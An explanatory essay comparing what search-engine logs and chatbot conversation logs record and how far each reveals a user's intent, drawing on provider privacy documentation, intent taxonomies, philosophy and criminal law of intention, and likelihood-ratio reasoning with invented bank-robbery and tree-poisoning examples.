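# Whether chatbot conversations reveal more intent than search queries

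## What a search log and a chat log record

Search engines and AI chatbots both keep records of what people ask them, and police, courts and the companies' own safety teams sometimes use those records to work out what a person meant to do. A search engine's record consists mainly of queries, the words a person types in each request, while a chatbot's record consists of conversations. Pfefferkorn observes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbots have replaced the traditional search engine for many users. Anyone trying to detect misuse therefore has a practical reason to ask whether a conversation reveals more of a person's intent than a series of queries did.

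Suppose someone wants to learn how a particular poison works. If they use a search engine, they type several queries, click on some results and read some pages. The provider, meaning the company that runs the search engine or chatbot and stores its logs, records the queries and clicks, and each website can log the visit. Other companies may also receive data. For example, a site that uses Google's advertising or analytics tools may send Google the page's address, the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies their connection) and cookies, according to Google's *Control how your activity across the web is saved & used*. If the person asks a chatbot instead, it may answer entirely from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, without sending a search query or visiting a page. The only record is then one conversation, held by one provider.

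ChatGPT usually answered without searching the web in the histories that 310 people donated for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Of 690,754 prompts with their answers, 42,273, or about 6%, involved a web search. That share has been rising, so an average over whole histories understates the current share.

On one view, losing the scattered queries matters little. They showed what someone looked up, whereas people explain themselves to a chatbot, which makes a harmful plan easier to see. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the core of this argument, that a request which looks ordinary or ambiguous alone can mean something very different beside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Privacy advocates see much the same thing and worry about it. Pfefferkorn describes an ever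 more comprehensive log of a person's life, "a treasure trove for law enforcement". Neither side compares the conversation with the whole search trail it replaces, which would require listing what each one records.

### The search log

Google publishes a list of what it saves for people who sign in, under a setting it is now phasing in. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the record can include:

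- search queries, the results a person views and the ads they click on
- images they upload, and recordings and transcripts of voice searches
- information from sites they visit through the search services
- places they look at in Maps, and travel they book through Flights and Hotels
- the type of device, and a general location based partly on the IP address.

Each saved item carries a date and time, and Google may also show the location, device and app.

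Clicks in a search log can distinguish two people who typed the same query. After searching for a drug's name, one might open a page on overdose treatment and the other a page on what a post-mortem would detect.

A search history is all the queries and clicks recorded for one person or account over time, and providers already use earlier queries to interpret later ones. Google's *How Search works with your activity* gives the example of someone who searches for chocolate cake and then types "how to make"; Google may predict that they want to make chocolate frosting. A long conversation should therefore be compared with an evening's or a month's queries, because comparing it with a single query exaggerates how much the conversation reveals relative to search.

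The search record has gaps because Google saves searches to an account only when the person has signed in and left the setting on. Google also warns that a shared device can mix in someone else's activity. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the company saves activity in Chrome, YouTube and its chatbot Gemini under separate settings. Even one company's record of one person is therefore split across several places.

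### The chat log

A prompt is one message that a user sends to a chatbot. A turn is one message from either the user or the chatbot, though Amani and colleagues count a prompt and its answer together as one turn. The chat log is the stored text of both sides of the conversation, with account and time data.

A chat log helps an investigator by recording both sides of the conversation. A search company knows which page someone opened but has to guess which part they read. A chatbot's provider has the exact text the chatbot gave the user and the user's reply, whether thanks, an objection or a request for a different method.

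Along with the text of a chat, a chatbot company holds much the same technical data as a search company. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with IP address, device, general location and the date and time of each request. The content differs more. OpenAI collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from other services the user connects. A chatbot's answer can also include a picture the user asked for.

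Stored memory also carries material from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user doesn't have to ask for any of this. ChatGPT now compiles memory in the background from many conversations and updates it over time. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. OpenAI also has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Turning memory off does not stop such limited safety uses.

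Memory looks like the richest field in the record, but it needs the most careful reading because a model wrote it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and treats them as descriptions that may be inaccurate and are partly built from inferences about sensitive matters. In OpenAI's evaluations, the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A stored note that a user "is angry with a former employer" may fairly paraphrase what the user typed, or the model may have inferred it from the plot of the user's novel.

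### One task in both logs

The invented entries below show what a search log and a chat log might record about a nurse in Chicago who is planning a move to Denver. Each entry belongs to a type of data that Google or OpenAI describes.

| | Search log | Chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | "denver vs chicago cost of living"; "2 bedroom denver dogs ok"; "transfer nursing license colorado" | "I start at a hospital in Denver on August 3. My divorce is final in June, I have my daughter half the week and I can pay $2,100 in rent. Where should I look?" |
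| What came back | The results she viewed | The full answer, with neighbourhoods and reasons |
| What she opened | A rental site, the licensing board's page, an ad for a moving firm | Perhaps the links she followed from the answer |
| Files and images | A photo of a building with a "for rent" sign | A draft lease; a picture she requested of her sofa in the new living room |
| Time and place | Date and time of each item, device, general area | Date and time of each message, device, general area |
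| From earlier | Months of other queries, by date | A stored note that she has a large dog |

The prompt contains the job, the start date, the budget and the custody arrangement, and no single query is nearly as detailed. But the search log would leave little doubt that she is moving. Unlike the conversation, it also records steps she took, such as opening the licensing page and clicking on the moving firm's ad. If she booked her flight through Google, the log includes that too. The divorce is the most intimate detail in the chat log, but it adds little to the evidence that she will move.

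### Chatbots that search and search engines that converse

The two kinds of record have begun to overlap. When ChatGPT searches the web, it typically rewrites the user's prompt into one or more short queries and sends them to a search company. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a molecule. The search company might receive "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come back, "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT can also add details from stored memory, so if it remembers that a user is vegan, a question about nearby restaurants can become a search for vegan ones. The search company may get the user's rough location, but OpenAI does not pass on the IP address or any account information. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and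 Edu* names Bing as a recipient and describes similar limits on what is shared.

So the search company has the queries but not the user's identity, and only the chatbot's provider can connect the two. The chatbot also writes the queries itself. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT sent about three queries for each prompt that led to a search, and each was far shorter than the typical prompt. Amani and colleagues found that some 80% of the terms in the opening queries appeared in the earlier conversation, and 30% in the latest prompt (the two overlap). Later queries grew more specific, adding dates, places and names. In an ordinary search history, this pattern can look like a person pursuing a particular goal. An investigator who didn't realize that a model had written the queries could mistake the software's routine behavior for the user's intent.

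How much of a search trail a chat leaves depends heavily on the product. When the same researchers gave several models an identical set of 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

Google's search history now includes answers from AI Mode, its conversational form of search, and users can resume old conversations there, so a search log can contain a conversation. A browser extension lets people make ChatGPT the default search engine in Chrome. Whatever they type in the address bar then starts a chat, so a chat log can contain just three keywords. "Search" and "chat" are better understood as two ways of writing, which usually but not always correspond to search companies and chatbot companies.

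Many people use both search engines and chatbots for the same task. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which followed a consenting panel across search engines, websites and chatbots for two months, found that people tend to start with search and turn to chatbots later. Some chat logs therefore begin partway through a task. The study used only times and site addresses, so it cannot show whether the earlier searches revealed more about intent than the chats did.

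### The claim as four premises

For one conversation to make up for the lost queries, clicks and visits, four things have to be true:

1. Conversations contain more than the trail they replace.
2. What they contain bears on intent.
3. Users write sincerely.
4. Someone can read the log and act on it.

The claim that chatbot conversations reveal more intent than search queries requires chat logs to be long and candid, and it requires someone to read them. Even a close reading may mislead if the user was making things up.

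There is good evidence that people tell chatbots a great deal. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT. Karnam, Weber and Gummadi (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found such disclosure becoming more common and more varied among 300 users. It is less clear whether chat logs reveal more than search histories. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 people in India, and they asked a model to infer personal traits from each source. The model inferred religion and income better from search queries, but age, education and voting preference better from ChatGPT logs. Because the test covered only personal traits, it doesn't show which record would better reveal what someone plans to do. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns that a single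 chat thread can be as revealing as a diary, but its sample prompts, such as "how to get abortion pills", could just as easily be search queries.

The most direct evidence on intent comes from OpenAI, a chatbot provider, which tested its models on long conversations that imitated high-risk situations. In these conversations, earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. After OpenAI trained the models to use that context, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Context can clearly change what a request means, but the tests concentrated on hard cases of that kind and scored the model's reply. They did not measure how often real people, with or without a harmful plan, leave such context in a chat.

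The assumption that users are sincere is the hardest one to settle from documentation. EFF says people often tell a chatbot things they would share with nobody else. That is probably right for most users, but it is weaker evidence about the few who have a reason to hide something.

OpenAI states in its privacy policy that it monitors content to prevent misuse, but searching old conversations is harder. In a court filing in a copyright case, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, after which only limited data such as the creation date remain searchable. To find every conversation that mentions *The New York Times*, it would have to unpack billions of them. OpenAI was resisting an order to hand over 20 million conversations, so it had every reason to stress both the difficulty and the intrusion. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million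 ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, it compared reading complete conversations to overhearing a whole discussion instead of a five-second fragment. However, it had already started to unpack the 20 million conversations. In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order for all of them, as National Law Review reported in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

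## What "intent" means and what it takes to reveal it

The claim that chats reveal intent is hard to test because "intent" has at least three meanings. Search engine researchers use it to mean what a user wants from a search. Philosophers use "intention" to mean the purpose or plan behind an action, and criminal lawyers use "intent" to mean a state of mind that an offense requires. A chat log might establish what someone wanted from the chatbot without establishing that they had a plan or the state of mind required for an offense.

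### What a user wants from a search

Search intent is what a user wants from a search: a site, a fact or a transaction. This division comes from Broder's 2002 paper *A taxonomy of web search*, which sorted queries to AltaVista, an early search engine, into three classes. A navigational query is an attempt to reach a particular site, as when someone types "greyhound bus" to find the company's home page. An informational query is an attempt to find something to read on a topic, which is probably what someone who types "normocytic anemia" wants. A transactional query leads to further activity on a site, such as shopping or downloading a file.

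Broder called inferring intent from the query "usually a wild guess". To estimate how common each class was, Broder read 400 queries from AltaVista's log and surveyed its users, 3,190 of whom gave valid answers. Broder estimated that 30% of queries were transactional based on the log, and about 36% based on the survey. Those figures are fairly close, but only about one user in ten responded to the survey, and people who explain their searches may differ from those who don't. Queries with sexual content made up about 12% of the log but under 1% of the survey.

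Clicks can narrow down what a searcher wants. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), people who searched for "coca cola" on Bing clicked on the company's home page ten times as often as on its Wikipedia page. This suggests that most people who type the name want the company's site.

A chatbot can write, translate and advise as well as find things, so researchers have had to add to Broder's classes. *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists eight types of intent, including creative, educational and personal ones. It has no navigational type, and its transactional type covers requests such as translating a text or processing data. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses seven intents, chosen after checking an earlier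 list against ChatGPT logs, and reports a survey of 411 people about them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages much more coarsely, into asking, doing and expressing, and puts 49% of them under asking. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) says it is still an open question how well Broder's classes fit conversation, and cites a classification of 24,069 conversations in which only 19.3% of prompts were for looking up a fact.

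All these labels describe what the user wants back from the machine. If a robber and a customer both ask when a bank closes, both questions count as informational because both people want a fact. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) read 1,193 chatbot conversations and deliberately classified only what users observably asked for. They did so because people with very different motives can ask for the same thing, and a log does not always show whether a request is earnest, truthful or adversarial. A provider could therefore label every prompt correctly by search intent and still not know which users were dangerous.

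### Reasons and plans

The modern philosophical discussion of intention starts largely from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" has rejected the question, and the action, described in that way, was not intentional.

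Anscombe's central example is a man pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to the question "why?" redescribes the same action and gives a further intention in it. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) points out that the man himself reasoned in the opposite order, from the end to the means.

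An investigator reading a log also starts from the means and asks "Why?", but the log may stop after any of the answers. A search for pump parts leaves every "Why?" unanswered. A chatbot user might well volunteer the next reason, because it helps the chatbot give a better reply. This is the best argument that conversations reveal more, but it depends on the user giving the true reason.

Even a true answer may not settle whether the poisoning was intentional. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's definition, that answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she goes on to ask whether people can determine their intentions just by what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, holds that a man who pumps for pay poisons the household intentionally even though he does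 not intend to. This disagreement is about the concept, so a longer transcript of the man's thoughts would not resolve it.

Anscombe started from actions already under way, while Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from intentions for the future, which matter more to anyone hoping to prevent a crime. On this account, intentions are typically parts of larger plans, which guide what a person does later and coordinate it with everything else they mean to do. This separates intentions from desires. A person can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman (1987) developed this into a theory in which plans are partial, so people commit to an end first and fill in the means as they go.

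On this theory, someone with a plan has gaps to fill, so a log might show them asking about means, settling on a place and a date, and no longer asking about options that don't fit. "I hate my boss" expresses a feeling and "I wish he were dead" a desire, and neither commits the speaker to anything. A run of planning questions is better evidence of a plan than an outburst like these, whether the questions go to a search engine or a chatbot. It is still far from conclusive, because a novelist planning a fictional robbery has the same gaps to fill. Some intentions also leave no trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book, and no record of that person's activity would show the intention.

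### What the criminal law requires

Criminal intent is the state of mind that the law requires for an offense. American states define it in their own statutes, many of which draw on the *Model Penal Code*, a text written as a pattern for legislatures. The Code distinguishes four states of mind. If the people in the house die, the man at the pump has killed them:

- purposely, if their deaths were his conscious object
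- knowingly, if he was aware that his pumping was practically certain to kill them
- recklessly, if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing them
- negligently, if he should have been aware of such a risk.

For recklessness and negligence the Code adds that the lapse must be a gross one by the standards of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

In the Code, "with intent" means purposely. The man who knew about the poison and was only doing his job therefore acted knowingly but without intent, and his guilt depends on whether the offense requires knowledge or purpose. A chat log can be much better evidence of knowledge than of purpose. If a chatbot warned a user that a certain dose would be fatal, and the user replied to the warning, the log is good evidence that the user knew this, but it does not show that the user wanted anyone to die.

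Purpose can also be conditional. Under the Code, someone who means to rob a bank only if a single guard is on duty still has the purpose of robbing it. The exception is when the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent.

Besides a guilty state of mind, the Code requires conduct that includes a voluntary act. Typing a question is voluntary, but it is rarely the act that the offense forbids. Under the Code's rule on attempts, a person who has not yet committed the crime must have taken a substantial step toward it that strongly corroborates their purpose. Mere preparation is not enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who buys flour and eggs is only preparing to bake until they turn on the oven. Asking how many guards a bank has looks more like preparation. But the line is not sharp, because scouting the intended place of the crime can count as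 a substantial step if it corroborates the purpose strongly enough.

Fantasy also falls short because the person may not intend to carry it out. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), a kidnapping conspiracy case summarized by Justia, a federal appeals court found the link between fantasy and intent too tenuous for fantasy alone to be probative.

### From a topic to a resolve

These meanings can be ordered from what a text is about to what its writer is going to do. In the table's example, a user asks a chatbot about the guards at a particular bank.

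| Rung | What it is | In the example | What the text can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the words are about | Bank security | The topic itself |
| Task | What the user wants done now | Find out how many guards the branch has | The task itself, often with help from earlier turns |
| Goal | What the user wants the result for | A robbery, a novel or a job application | A stated goal, which may be false |
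| Plan | The steps the user has chosen | Friday, at closing time, by the side door | A set of steps, which may be fictional |
| Resolve to act | A settled commitment to carry out the plan | The user will go on Friday unless something stops them | Only evidence from which to infer it |

Search intent mostly refers to the user's task. Asking Anscombe's question "Why?" about the task leads to the goal behind it, and Bratman's account covers the plan for reaching that goal and the resolve to carry it out. A crime of purpose requires a harmful goal, and an attempt also requires a real-world step toward it.

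Inferring what someone is trying to do from what they ask is harder than it looks. For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport and collected 720 examples of what visitors had asked them. Depending on the visitor's task, a question that began "Where is" sometimes called for a location and sometimes for directions. The clerks could often tell which was needed because they knew how airports work. Kilian and Elsweiler note that search queries are often ambiguous and give little context. Requests to chatbots can have the same faults.

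Chatbot users may be spelling out their tasks less than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the requested action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Later turns such as "Continue" or "Try again" account for part of the fall, but the share also dropped among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. People chose to share these conversations, and ChatGPT's users changed considerably between the two years, so the figures don't show that any one person became terser. A user can also leave out the verb and still explain the purpose. But the trend doesn't support the idea that people explain themselves more fully as they get used to chatbots.

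Earlier turns often supply what a short prompt leaves out. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, used a model to classify one prompt from each conversation and gave it three others as context, because no one can classify "give me 10 more" without knowing what the user wants more of. A search history also provides some context, but typing "10 more" into a search engine returns nothing useful, so people soon learn to write queries that stand alone.

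Above the task on the ladder, the user's words are claims that may be false. "I'm going to rob the bank on Friday" would place someone at the top of the ladder if it were true, but a character in a screenplay can say the same thing. A reader has to decide whether the user has a real goal, whether the steps belong to a real plan, and whether the user will go through with it. What users do is usually a better guide to their resolve than what they say. Some actions appear in the logs, such as a booking made through a search engine, but many appear in neither search nor chatbot logs.

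### Putting a number on "reveals more"

A likelihood ratio makes the comparison between records precise. It is how many times more probable a piece of text is from someone with a harmful plan than from someone without one:

likelihood ratio = P(text, given a harmful plan) ÷ P(text, given no harmful plan)

A ratio of 1 means that the text does nothing to separate the two groups. Above 1 it points toward a harmful plan, and below 1 it points away from one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when it is written in odds:

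posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds of a harmful plan before anyone reads the text, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward.

Suppose a user asks when a bank branch closes. A robber and a customer would both need to know this. If each would ask with probability 0.3 (an invented number), the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the question doesn't change the odds that the user is a robber.

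The user then asks how many guards the branch has. Suppose a robber who had asked about closing time would also ask this with probability 0.2, and a harmless user with probability 0.0001. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,000. The question about closing time didn't change the odds that the user is a robber, but this one multiplies them by 2,000, even if the user never mentions a robbery.

The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but the conclusion also depends on the prior odds. If police already had a tip that put the odds at 1 to 10, the question about guards would raise them to 200 to 1. If nobody knew anything about the user and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000,000, the same question would raise them to 1 to 500, and the user would still almost certainly be harmless.

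The strength of the evidence also depends on whom the robber is compared with. The figure of 0.0001 is an average over all harmless users, most of whom would never think of asking about guards. The few who do might be security contractors, nervous customers or crime novelists. A novelist writing about a robbery might ask with probability 0.2, the same as a robber, so the ratio between those two is 1. The question about guards is therefore strong evidence that the user has some unusual interest in bank security, but it doesn't show which one. Getting from the user's topic to their goal requires further text or conduct that a robber would produce more often than a novelist.

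The same arithmetic applies to chatbots and search engines. If robbers and harmless users were each as likely to type the question about guards into a search engine as into a chatbot, the ratio would still be 2,000. A conversation reveals more about intent only if it draws out telling details that the same person would not have left in a search log.

### Why the ratios do not simply multiply

It is tempting to give every turn its own ratio and multiply them all together. That works only when the turns are independent within each group, meaning that among robbers, and separately among harmless users, having asked one question makes a person neither more nor less likely to ask another. Questions in a real conversation are seldom like that. The correct rule for two turns is:

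ratio for both turns = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The example above followed this rule, since both probabilities for the question about guards were for people who had already asked about closing time. Suppose the user then asks whether the guards are armed and when their shift changes. Harmless users who asked how many guards there were mostly have some reason to care about guards, so they are likely to ask these questions too. If a robber would ask each further question with probability 0.5 and these harmless users with probability 0.4, each one multiplies the ratio by only 1.25, giving a total of 2,000 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 3,125. If each new question were instead considered alone, it might also have a ratio of 2,000, and multiplying the three ratios would give 8 billion, which would make almost anyone look guilty.

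A user's messages to a chatbot depend partly on what the chatbot says, whereas a list of typed queries has no such dependence. If the chatbot ends an answer by offering to explain how bank guards work, many curious users will reply "yes". A summary of the conversation might make that request for information about guards look like the user's own idea, but its ratio could be close to 1. Search engines suggest queries too, so search logs also have this problem to some extent.

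Dependence can also make the correct ratio larger than the product. A user might ask when a neighbor will be away and later ask how to open a window from outside. Many harmless people have a reason to ask one of these questions, because they water the neighbor's plants or have lost their own keys. If a burglar would ask each question with probability 0.1 and a harmless person with probability 0.01, each question alone has a ratio of 10. If the two were independent, the ratio for both would be 100. But half the burglars who ask the first question might go on to ask the second, while harmless people who ask the first are no more likely than anyone else to have lost their keys. The second question then has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50, and the ratio for both is 10 × 50, or 500. A reader who saw only one question would miss most of the evidence, which is the strongest mathematical reason to keep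 the context of a request.

Other additions leave the suspicion unchanged or reduce it. The user who asked about guards might write another five hundred words about parking, wheelchair access and the queue at lunchtime. If robbers and harmless users were equally likely to write them, the ratio would stay at 2,000. Or the user might add, "I take over as manager of the branch on Monday and have to arrange cover for the holidays." Suppose a robber would invent this with probability 0.002 and a harmless person who had asked about guards would write it with probability 0.1. The new sentence then has a ratio of 0.02, which reduces the total from 2,000 to 40. This also reveals something about intent, because the sentence is good evidence that the user is harmless, but only if the reader has correctly estimated how often robbers lie.

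On average, extra text helps a reader who knows the true probabilities. Across everyone who has a harmful plan, the expected logarithm of the ratio cannot fall when a message is added. This guarantee applies when comparing a conversation with a shorter part of it, but not with a search history, because each contains things the other lacks. For example, forty turns about bank security might have a total ratio of 2,000. A search log might contain only the query about guards, also with a ratio of 2,000, and a click on an advertisement for replica pistols. If a robber who had typed the query would click with probability 0.1 and a harmless user who had typed it would click with probability 0.001, the click would multiply the ratio by 100. The search log would then have a ratio of 200,000, with perhaps a dozen words in it.

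## What longer prompts and follow-up questions add

A conversation can make up for lost searches only if it contains more than they did. The usual evidence that it does is that people type a few words into a search engine but write whole sentences to a chatbot. Prompts are longer on average, but many are nearly as short as searches, and much of the text in the long ones has nothing to do with the user's purpose.

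### How long queries and prompts are

Web searches are usually very short. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites a sample of roughly 15 million MSN search queries averaging 2.4 words, with 90.3% shorter than five words. That log is old, and queries were already getting longer at the time. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety* (2026) examined a newer sample of 15,304 queries from one month on an online vehicle marketplace, whose search box accepts ordinary sentences. The mean was 4.8 words, the median was 3, and almost one query in five was a single word.

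The same researchers had people write vehicle queries for the study, mostly from cards describing an imagined buyer. Those queries averaged 14.3 words, about three times as many as the real ones. Prompts written for research may therefore be longer than those people write for themselves.

For chatbots, the gap between mean and median is much wider. Yesilyurt (2025), in *I Analyzed 1827 Real User Prompts from ChatGPT*, collected ChatGPT links from Google's index and the Internet Archive and extracted the prompt stored in each address. The prompts had a mean length of 42 words and a median of 11. A few very long prompts can produce such a gap, as nine prompts of 11 words and one of 321 would. Some of the prompts, such as "C# throw", could have gone into a search box unchanged. Yesilyurt, who writes about search marketing, acknowledges that the sample does not represent ChatGPT use as a whole,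 since it contains only prompts that ended up in public links, and many of them are about code.

Marketers often quote a starker contrast, of 3.4 words for a Google search against 60 for a ChatGPT prompt. The 60-word figure comes from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Similarweb puts the average Google search at "three or four words" and credits its report *2025 Generative AI Landscape*. Search Engine Journal gives 3.4 words as the American average for Google, but compares it with 80 words for ChatGPT. The popular contrast may therefore combine numbers from two different comparisons. Search Engine Land reports a third estimate, from its owner Semrush, of 23 words per ChatGPT prompt in late 2024.

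All of these figures are averages, so a few pasted documents could account for much of the difference between them. The longest prompt in Semrush's data had 2,712 words. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, even one as large as the 2 billion searches and 8 million prompts that Similarweb advertises for one of its comparisons.

Estimates of prompt length conflict most for prompts that make ChatGPT search the web, the closest equivalent to a search query. Semrush found that prompts averaged only 4.2 words when search was on. But in the donated histories that Amani and colleagues studied, nearly 80% of the prompts behind ChatGPT's web queries had more than 20 terms. Perhaps people who switched search on in 2024 were deliberately using ChatGPT as a search engine, whereas ChatGPT now often searches automatically. The typical prompt is probably longer than the typical query, but nobody has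 established by how much.

Longer requests also reveal some things about a person more readily than others. *KuaiSearch* (2026), a data set of real shopping searches, shows which products people clicked on or bought after queries of different lengths. Longer queries generally led to a narrower range of product categories, so the extra words clarified what the shopper was looking for. But even fairly detailed queries revealed little about which brand the shopper preferred, and the researchers suggest that learning this may require the shopper's long-term history.

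### What people use chatbots for

Prompt length varies with what the user wants. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed and released 24,069 conversations that 11,650 users had on a public website of the same name over seven weeks in spring 2025. Users put prompts to two unnamed chatbots with web access and could vote for the better answer. The researchers used a model to sort the prompts by intent, and its labels agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Requests to look up a fact made up 19.3% of prompts and averaged 17.2 words. The other prompts, which ranged from requests for recommendations to creative writing, averaged 66.7 words.

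People who want a fact write fairly short prompts even to a chatbot, while requests for advice, analysis or a piece of writing raise the average length. The sample is also skewed, because visitors came to compare chatbots, so some may have typed prompts to test them, and the site's search mode encouraged questions that need the web. Miroyan and colleagues relied on users' own votes because "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt".

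*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger sample from OpenAI, with one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. A model classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context, and the researchers read none of the messages themselves. By July 2025, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of messages, while writing and seeking information each accounted for about 24%.

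These three uses require different amounts of context. Information-seeking questions, which the study describes as a very close substitute for web search, have the same answer for everyone. A runner can get the Boston Marathon qualifying times without explaining anything. Practical guidance depends on the user, so a runner who wants a training plan has to give their goals and current fitness. A chat log is therefore most likely to contain information that a search log lacks when the user asks for advice.

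Writing requests produce long prompts for a different reason. About two-thirds of them ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. A 600-word prompt may consist of one instruction and someone else's email, and an investigator who attributed all of it to the user would be misled.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. But people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at that volume, that share would be about 50 million messages a day.

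Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. Someone who had discussed a crime might well have deleted the conversation, or OpenAI might have banned them. The study's percentages therefore describe ordinary use and may miss many of the people an investigator would most like to find.

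OpenAI now updates this research regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and again leaves out business accounts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still lead, but making and analyzing images and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. Outside work, asking for information or advice remains the largest category. People who request a picture or a spreadsheet describe it in detail but may not say what it is for.

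*Rethinking Search Intent* (Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák, 2025) asked users why they wanted what they asked for, which none of these other studies did. In it, 82 people opened their own search histories and chatbot conversations and described their last three sessions on each, giving 246 sessions per platform. For each session, participants reported their immediate goal, the situation that prompted it, the longer-term goal behind it and what they did with the result. Most sessions on both platforms were informational, and almost nobody used a chatbot to reach a particular website. Some sessions changed type partway through, for example from looking for information to making a purchase.

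These findings are preliminary and reported without percentages, and a sample of 82 people is too small to show much about rare purposes. Looking at their logs helped participants remember what they had done, but they could still give a more respectable reason for an embarrassing search. The study's design is its most useful part because it collects goals that aren't in the logs.

### How a conversation draws out context

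Much of what a conversation might add depends on a second prompt, and often there isn't one. In Search Arena, only 22.4% of conversations went beyond the first exchange. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) cites older search logs in which, coincidentally, 22.4% of sessions had more than one query, with an average of 1.7 queries per session. WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote, also averages 1.7 exchanges per conversation.

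Conversations on ChatGPT itself can be much longer. The 300 people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation. All were regular users, with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, but this does not fully explain the difference, since WildChat users who met the same conditions averaged only 2.6. The donated conversations also varied widely in length (standard deviation 17.8), so here too a few very long ones probably raise the mean.

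When a conversation continues, it can reveal more about the user's purpose. Asking how to kill a large oak tree is as ambiguous in a chatbot's first message as it is in a search box, though most people who ask presumably have a tree of their own to remove.

First, the user may volunteer a reason because it leads to a better answer. They might add that the tree shades their vegetable beds, so the chatbot can suggest pruning instead. On a traditional search engine, the extra words might only bring up pages about vegetables.

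Second, the chatbot may ask for information it needs, such as whose land the tree stands on. The user replies that the land belongs to a neighbor. This is the most important fact in the conversation so far, and the user might never have mentioned it if the chatbot hadn't asked.

Third, the user may reject the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot suggests talking to the neighbor, the user might reply that the neighbor has already refused twice and must not find out. That reply rules out the most innocent explanation, that the user hadn't thought of asking.

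Finally, the user adds practical constraints. The neighbor is away from August 9 to 16, the user can spend $50, and the tree has to look diseased. Each detail helps the chatbot tailor its answer, and together they are close to a plan, with a place, a date and a budget.

The same process can just as easily clear someone. Another user might explain that they own the tree, its roots are lifting the foundations, the city has issued a permit, and they have $600 for a contractor. In both cases, the chatbot has drawn out facts that the opening question didn't include.

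A search history might also have revealed the first user's plan. Searching for "kill oak tree without anyone knowing" and then "penalty for poisoning neighbor's tree" reveals nearly as much in eleven words. But people generally type what they expect to find on a page, so their searches probably wouldn't include the neighbor's two refusals or the dates of the holiday.

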